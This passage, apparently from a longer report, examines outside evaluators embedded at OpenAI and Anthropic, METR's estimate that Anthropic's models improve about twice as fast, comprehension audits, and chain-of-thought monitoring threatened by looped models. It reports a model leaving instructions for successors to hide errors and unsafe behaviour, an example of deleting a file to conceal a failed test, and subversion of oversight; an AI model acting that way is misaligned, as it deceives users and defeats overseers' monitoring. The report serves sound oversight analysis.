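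OpenAI's assessors get narrower access. Depending on the assessment, they can use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

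Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read employees' messages on the company's internal Slack. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An approved list of interviewees makes finding them harder. For example, if an engineer noticed that a monitoring system had failed for a weekend during a training run, and her manager never recorded it, Apollo would have no reason to suggest her name. She might also not want to raise the matter if OpenAI had to hear about it first.

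OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

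This is a fair defence of the assessments as a pilot, but they are still not what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the agreements, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

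On 29 September, Apollo Research published a post arguing that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted less access for the pilot, which it called an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Apollo may have judged correctly that some access was better than none, but when a company can choose among several evaluators, each has a reason to accept terms it has publicly called inadequate.

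### Who sets the questions

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could engage in subversion, meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
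4. If a model reasoned about subversion, people or monitoring systems could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. The questions probably came at least partly from Apollo, which had published its own framework on 1 October, with four claims that every safety case on deceptive models should make. They are also good questions, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

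The third claim shows why partial access is a problem. Apollo can disprove it with one example, but to support it, Apollo needs confidence that the records it hasn't read contain none. Suppose models attempted subversion in five of 100,000 internal sessions, and Apollo examines a random tenth of the sessions and catches every attempt in them. The chance that it misses all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the company chooses which sessions to provide, nobody can calculate that chance. A good report would therefore need to include how many sessions OpenAI ran, how many Apollo examined and who selected them.

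METR has more freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities within its assignment. It will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR proposed in October, when METR said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

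Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because METR's staff at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He expects them to find real problems in the parts they review but to leave other parts unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

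Both views are reasonable. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them over four months, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. That is a large improvement. But even if all six only read for eight hours a day, together they would finish about 80 million-token transcripts, a small fraction of the number from the Hugging Face attack alone. So Apollo will also have to rely on AI for most of the reading.

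In negotiations, the companies considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to keep them from carrying secrets to a rival. This would make the shortage worse. If the ban applied to individuals, METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between the two companies. Either version would also make it harder to notice when two companies had made the same mistake.

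### What the evaluators can publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without editorial control. But as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for strict limits on what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). One of them said the companies had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

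Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports and said it only removed confidential information. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how far apart the two sides were. But METR felt it necessary to propose publicly on 14 October that companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement the next day.

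That agreement is a clear improvement on earlier practice. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, so readers will at least know that something was removed and whether METR objects.

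METR had already shown it would publish an unwelcome finding. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic for income might have hesitated to publish this review.

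Apollo's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

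The rule has some justification, because an employee can be mistaken and written confirmation is better evidence than a casual remark. But that confirmation may have to come from the company under examination. Suppose the engineer who noticed the monitoring failure did get to speak to Apollo. OpenAI could refuse to confirm what she said and withhold the system's logs for security reasons. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined an attestation, but not that the monitor had been off for a weekend, so readers wouldn't know whether to worry.

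Evaluators also face pressure that isn't written into their contracts. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs an evaluation company, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood had already admitted to feeling this pressure when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack.

### The Forum's five conditions

Evaluators and academics published a standard for judging the companies' terms on 18 September, before the companies had settled most of them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) began with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and had over 200 by October. Some signatories have an interest in the outcome. The letter asks for secure funding for evaluators, and Transluce's chief executive signed it. But a company that accepted the conditions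 would also face more scrutiny, and readers can judge each condition on its merits.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: full editorial control, no company ownership, no other significant business, no payment that depends on findings | Mostly met, apart from redactions | Not met, because of the joint business group | Varies: METR is the most independent, Goodfire's role the most doubtful |
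| Variety: several organisations covering different risks, free to disagree in public | Partly met: SecureBio covers biology but needs approval to publish | Adds a second general evaluator | Partly met: four organisations, but all study alignment or safeguards |
| Transparency: open methods and terms, direct contact with the board, narrow and time-limited redactions | Partly met: METR can dispute redactions in public | Unsettled in October | Partly met: Apollo can describe gaps, but the interview rule restricts what it can publish |
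| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Weak: METR needs no fee, but Anthropic controls its access | Weak: Anthropic controls both payment and access | Weak: Apollo's pilot ends after four months, and it needs OpenAI's consent to continue |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Nearly met, depending on architecture | Unsettled in October | Not met |

These verdicts are this report's own, based on the terms that the companies and evaluators have announced. One of them depends on the dispute over architecture. The Forum lets a company redact intellectual property from a publication, but the only information it lets a company withhold from evaluators is sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if it only kept its architecture out of METR's reports, but not if it kept METR from seeing the architecture.

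Protection from retaliation is the condition furthest from being met, and better contracts alone won't fix it. A contract can bar a company from suing an evaluator over an unflattering report, but it can't easily make the company renew the contract. One remedy would be for companies to pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to appoint evaluators for fixed terms. A company then couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, and evaluators would no longer depend on donors. But companies would have to give up choosing their own evaluators, which none has offered to do.

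### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners also work among the staff, see confidential records all year and get to know the institution well. They can notice gradual changes that a yearly visitor would miss, which is the main reason for embedding evaluators in an AI company.

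But American bank examiners can do their work whether or not the bank welcomes them. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, impose fines or remove managers. The bank also helps to pay for its supervision through compulsory fees, so it can't cut off the money after a harsh report. Some banks have switched regulators, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 by changing its legal form, but they can't operate without one.

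METR has none of these powers. Anthropic invited it, can refuse to show it certain records and could end the arrangement. If METR found a dangerous training run, it could only tell the company and the public and wait for a response. Krell adds that large banks have whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that their agencies have developed over decades. Rotation matters because examiners who stay for years may start to adopt the bank's point of view.

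Regulators with legal powers may not use them in time, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned to Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman and dismissed her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront Goldman.

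METR does have one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, while their reports are confidential. If legislators ever give AI evaluators an examiner's legal powers, they should let the evaluators keep the right to publish.

### What evaluators can do about a bad finding

None of the announced agreements gives an evaluator the authority to stop a company's work, and the Forum's conditions don't require it. An evaluator that finds a serious problem can report it to the company and publish what the contract allows, but it then depends on somebody with more power to respond, such as a state attorney general. In the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An evaluator's report could be evidence in such a case, but the court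 would rule long after the research was done.

The companies' own boards offer a quicker route. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace the directors it elects. The Forum's demand for prompt, unfiltered contact with boards matters because it would let evaluators take a warning directly to people who can act on it. Otherwise, the managers responsible for a project might decide how much of the warning the directors hear.

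A company could also give evaluators limited authority to stop work by contract. It might promise not to resume a paused training run until an outside team had confirmed the repairs. Under that contract, OpenAI would have had to wait for METR and Redwood's tests before it resumed training in October. The company would lose time whenever the evaluators were slow, so the contract would need to set them a deadline and clearly define what counts as a repair.

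The Decoder reports that before his September essay, Amodei called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. He compared this with the inspections aircraft must pass before they enter service. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. By early December he had published a second essay, which Mowshowitz describes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as proposing five elements as a minimum for AI legislation. An agency that inspects models before they go on sale would still act too late to affect most research, unless its powers also covered training and internal use.

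No company has invited an evaluator to decide whether its research should be done at all. Apollo's four claims are about whether a model might work against its developer, so a system designed to replace every human researcher could satisfy all four if it obeyed its developer. METR's assignment at Anthropic is wider and lets it publish facts about how far the company has automated its research, as it did in November. Those facts are useful to anyone who wants to argue about the goal of automating research, but the terms don't require Anthropic to justify that goal to METR.

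Evaluators would be a poor choice to decide how quickly machines should take over research. They are six specialists in AI risk whom the company itself selected, and they have no mandate to decide this for everyone else. They would be better as witnesses before a body that has that mandate. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, testified to the US Senate about deceptive AI on 30 September, before OpenAI announced the pilot. A committee could call him back and ask what his team had seen. If he testified voluntarily, he would have to stay within OpenAI's confidentiality terms, but a subpoena would probably override them.

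## What outsiders could establish about AI that does AI research

The automation of AI research is a good test of how much outsiders can establish. Companies have announced it as a goal and published figures on their progress, and one has let an evaluator examine the records behind those figures. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A further step would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

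Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues report, using Anthropic's figures, that Claude is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's research.

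Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the index, which Anthropic acknowledges is a weakness. A model might give too much credit to work that resembles its own. If that bias stayed constant, the 26% figure would be wrong, but the rise since February would still be evidence of a real increase. Outsiders can't test for bias without seeing the tasks, and they would also need to know how Anthropic counts them. If Claude led 26 tasks out of 100, and those would each take a person an hour while the other 74 would each take a week, Claude would have led less than 1% of the work.

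People are already building forecasts on this index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and has automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. Any flaw in the ratings carries over into the forecast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to find out whether using AI for research is making Anthropic's models improve faster, which is more useful to know than who does the work. It also asked how much of any acceleration came from AI and what might stop progress from speeding up further. These questions matter for safety because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if each model helps to build the next one sooner.

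The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It was separate from the agreement to embed METR's staff and began before it. As usual, METR took no payment.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, and data on how efficient its training methods had become. METR also saw headcounts, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that models had done on their own. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, though these left out some especially sensitive topics. Two of Anthropic's researchers met METR often and helped collect and analyse the data. The company refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

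Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR therefore relied on Anthropic for those models' scores, much as a financial analyst relies on a company's accounts.

### How much faster

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models by the day most employees could use them.

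They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR said the figures differed because METR had included newer, unreleased models. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

The last column of the table converts each estimate into the number of months the same progress would have taken at the old pace.

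| Estimate | Speed compared with the old pace | Old-pace progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| Same analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | 20 months |
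| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | 24 months (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces the much wider range in the second row, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

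METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The overall judgement of "about 2" also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Choosing which experiment to run next is not such a task, so research ability may have grown more slowly than the scores. METR gives this as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently and that the index sometimes understates practical gains.

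### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, the same 80% means that AI has added about a quarter to the old pace. METR considers both figures plausible, though AI's contribution would be much larger in the first case.

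AI still mostly assists human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. METR also heard of early signs that models will soon contribute more on their own.

In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very weak evidence. Even an accurate answer would not show how fast the company was moving, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for computing power.

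Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures could be compatible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her calculation goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She puts this at 2 to 3 times.
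2. Improving methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to get through 4 to 9 times as much work to improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure must keep rising just to sustain the new pace. She settles on about 10 times.

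The second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had a weight of 70% instead of half, tripling the rate at which methods improve would take about five times the labour, not nine. Cotra says substantially higher or lower figures are plausible. The model is therefore rough, and its match with the staff polls, which were taken by emoji vote, is interesting but could be a coincidence.

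METR found no significant shortage of new methods, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Eleven weeks may have been too short for METR to reach a stable view.

Outsiders still learned something from the assessment that they hadn't worked out themselves. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The top of Greenblatt's forecast is still within the range that wouldn't surprise METR, so the new evidence doesn't refute the forecast.

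### What readers can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on something they couldn't see. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

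The following table sorts the material by the question it would help to answer.

| Question | What the public has | What the public must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress sped up? | The trend in test scores, with its range of estimates | Scores of unreleased models; much of the other evidence of acceleration |
| Is AI the cause? | Poll results, some interview evidence and METR's guess of 80% | METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of it |
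| Could something slow it down? | METR's conclusion and its doubts about it | The analysis of particular bottlenecks |
| How good was the access? | A summary of the data and the number of interviews | The detailed description of the data |

Anyone can test the models that Anthropic has released. But Mowshowitz writes that a reader with only those models to go on could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included, and only Anthropic can run those. Outsiders will be able to check more if the company eventually releases them, though by then its researchers will probably be using newer ones.

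METR says the assessment does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could support several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so even readers who trust METR completely can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he thought that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that concern METR.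 He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

This is a good argument for hiding a training method. It is a weaker argument for hiding a judgement, such as whether researchers are running short of experiments worth trying, although even that could help a rival decide where to invest. Stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research is also more useful to competitors, so this argument is strongest for withholding the evidence that the public most needs.

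Embarrassment is a less likely motive than usual, because Anthropic was about to list its shares when METR published, and investors may well have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast. For the same reason, the company could also have benefited from an inflated speed-up, and readers can't rule out exaggeration in scores that METR did not reproduce.

Others could examine the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. A second evaluator could also read the assessment in confidence and announce whether it reached the same conclusions. This would be especially useful because METR's own team disagreed.

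### The threshold Anthropic set itself

Access did let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

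Both versions may have been sincere, since a company can believe that a number is probably under 2 and plausibly over it. But readers of the public version learned only that it was probably under 2. Without METR, they would not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold, or how unsure it was about which side it was on.

The number 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. The threshold has two parts, as Cotra summarises the version in force since July:

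- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research could plausibly explain the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

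The dispute partly depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy uses the *fastest* earlier sustained rate, while METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow. Suppose Anthropic had once sustained a pace 30% above the average for that period. A pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would then be less than 1.5 times the policy's baseline, well short of the threshold. An outsider who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy therefore needs the earlier data as well as the new scores.

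METR had less information in the spring. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By November, METR's work focused mainly on that possibility.

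### Measures that outsiders could track

A single assessment gives a picture of one company over a few months. In a 2026 proposal that Bodkin and colleagues summarise, Chan and colleagues suggest measures that companies could report regularly. Some track automation directly, such as models' scores on research tasks, improvements in computing efficiency and the views of staff. Others test whether people still have control of the work:

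- In oversight red-teaming, a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments, or otherwise subvert the research, and checks whether its usual monitoring catches it.
- In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company goes back over defects in its work, recording how serious each was, how long it took to find, and how much review it had received from people or machines.

The second kind of measure could reveal a problem that measuring speed alone would miss. If a company's output doubled but serious defects took three weeks to find instead of three days, its managers would have a reason to slow down even if every model scored well. But this measure works only after something has gone wrong, and nobody can count the undiscovered defects.

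*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that experts start from such different assumptions about how research works that new data may not settle their disagreements. With METR's results, for example, someone who expects runaway progress can point to the lack of bottlenecks, while someone who doesn't can point to the narrow range of tasks.

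These measures also don't come with a level at which work should stop. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed limits on automation tied to the figures it reports. They also cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some of the 25 doubted that anyone could define a useful red line, and one worried that making a line more concrete would make it less relevant to the danger.

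### Testing whether people understand the work

In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor asks staff to explain their research without help from AI. These audits are meant to provide a stopping rule that doesn't depend on measuring speed. The rule is that people must understand the research they are responsible for. Anthropic's index doesn't measure whether they do, because a person can supervise and approve a task that Claude "leads" without understanding the result.

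There are signs that AI researchers are losing understanding of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code now. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, did not save much time. The experiments tested learning a library rather than running a research programme, but laboratory researchers also have to learn what their models have built.

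An audit can cover any contribution, such as a new training dataset or a completed experiment, however many AI agents worked on it. No single person has to know everything, as long as someone in the group understands each important part. Bodkin and colleagues set three standards:

| Standard | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it |
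| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The last row is a sensible concession, since nobody in the field can fully explain why a large model does what it does. It also means a team could pass while building a system whose behaviour it couldn't predict.

A team that fails must stop work on the contribution and hold back any release that depends on it, though the team can appeal. If failures keep recurring, the unit responsible loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

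Auditors would examine only a sample. If people failed to understand one contribution in 20, a random sample of 40 would include at least one such case about 87% of the time. If the problem affected one contribution in 1,000, the chance would be only 4%. Audits are therefore much better at finding a general decline in understanding than a single dangerous experiment. They would also slow the work, because staff would have to spend time studying what their models had done. Bodkin and colleagues largely intend this, and they expect people to check their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it.

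### Slowing down and choosing the goal

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the speed of AI development in July 2026, two months before Amodei made his own call to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. METR was examining Anthropic's records when Amodei published his essay, and Anthropic finished training Model 4 that month or the next. The company's progress was therefore speeding up while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down. He had asked for a joint slowdown and none had begun, so this wasn't quite hypocrisy, but it shows that his call had had little effect by October.

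The best argument against slowing down is that people would wait longer for the benefits. Suppose automated research could deliver a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a slowdown delayed that treatment by a year, 100,000 more people would die. Anyone who favours a slowdown has to show that it prevents something worse, and METR's evidence is consistent with an acceleration so small that a slowdown might prevent little.

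Another argument against a slowdown is that automation would speed up safety research too. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to make progress on alignment as well as on deep learning. Whether this helps depends on which kind of research speeds up more. Capabilities research has an advantage because researchers can tell immediately from a test score whether a model has improved, while they may need months to judge whether a safety method works. Slowing only capabilities research would avoid the objection, but it may not be possible to separate the two.

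Commercial interests don't settle the matter. Nvidia would sell fewer chips under a rule that kept AI companies in their current positions, but the leading companies might like such a rule.

A speed limit would also be hard to enforce with current measurements. METR needed eleven weeks of deep access to produce an estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had cut its pace by a fifth, from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.5, the new figure would still have been within that interval. An agreement could instead limit things that are easier to measure. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. Inspectors could check a waiting period against access logs without having to assess how capable the model was.

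Even a perfectly enforced slowdown would not change the goal. People who object to AI replacing human researchers, or to one company owning the system that replaces them, would get the same outcome a few years later. The extra time would help them only if they could use it to make the case for a different outcome to someone with the power to decide.

No legislature, regulator or court is known to have ruled on whether companies should automate AI research. METR was asked a different question, which was how fast the automation was happening. The closest to an outside verdict is a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, which included the principle that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists cannot enforce it. Bodkin and colleagues add that approval means nothing if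 the person giving it doesn't understand the work. The principle also doesn't specify who must approve, so the company's own engineers could do it.

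## The dispute over models whose reasoning cannot be read

People can't meaningfully approve research done by AI unless they can follow what the AI is doing. They can often follow it now, because most leading models write out their reasoning before they act. In 2026, OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra to do somewhat more of its reasoning without writing it down. The public found out through a leak, and a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had argued for keeping models' reasoning readable.

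### What people learn from a chain of thought

If a model deletes a file during a long task, someone who sees only the deletion can't tell whether it was a mistake. If the model wrote beforehand that deleting the file would hide a failed test, someone who reads that reasoning knows why it did so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

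*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) calls it luck that people can monitor reasoning models by reading their reasoning; nobody invented the models for this purpose. The paper gives two reasons why such monitoring works. Standard models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, because their design limits how much they can work out between written words. They have also been bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, warned that monitoring could stop working if the text drifted away from plain English, if training put direct or indirect pressure on what models write, or if companies adopted designs that reason without text.

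Readable reasoning helps outsiders only if a company lets them read it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had that access, which the public lacks, and Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that they had relied on it heavily. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend publishing internal chains of thought because public pressure might lead companies to train models to produce nice-looking reasoning. That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves developers to choose who can read a model's reasoning, even when that reasoning is perfectly readable.

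### Why a company might give it up

A standard model passes each piece of text through its processing layers once and then writes the next piece. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes the text through some of its layers several times before writing the next piece. The extra passes produce long lists of numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese" because the model can use them but people can't read them.

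Suppose a model has 100 layers. If it runs 20 of them five times, it goes through 80 + 5 × 20 = 180 layers before writing the next piece of text, 1.8 times as many as if it ran every layer once. If it runs the same 20 layers 100 times, it goes through 2,080, nearly 21 times as many. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why even limited repetition of layers worries people. An engineer can change a single number to turn the first design, which leaves most hard reasoning in the written text, into the second, which might not.

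The main attraction of these models is lower cost. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also gives a company some commercial secrecy, because it is harder for rivals to copy by training their own models on it.

It is less certain whether such designs will eventually be more capable. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* includes the argument that, in the limit, unwritten reasoning is strictly more powerful, since a model that can pass on its full internal state isn't restricted to what fits into words. Against this, people rely on language for much of their thinking, even if it isn't their main medium, and nobody had made a fully opaque design work at scale despite considerable effort. Astra's limited use of looping doesn't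 settle the question.

### From a joint warning to two proposals

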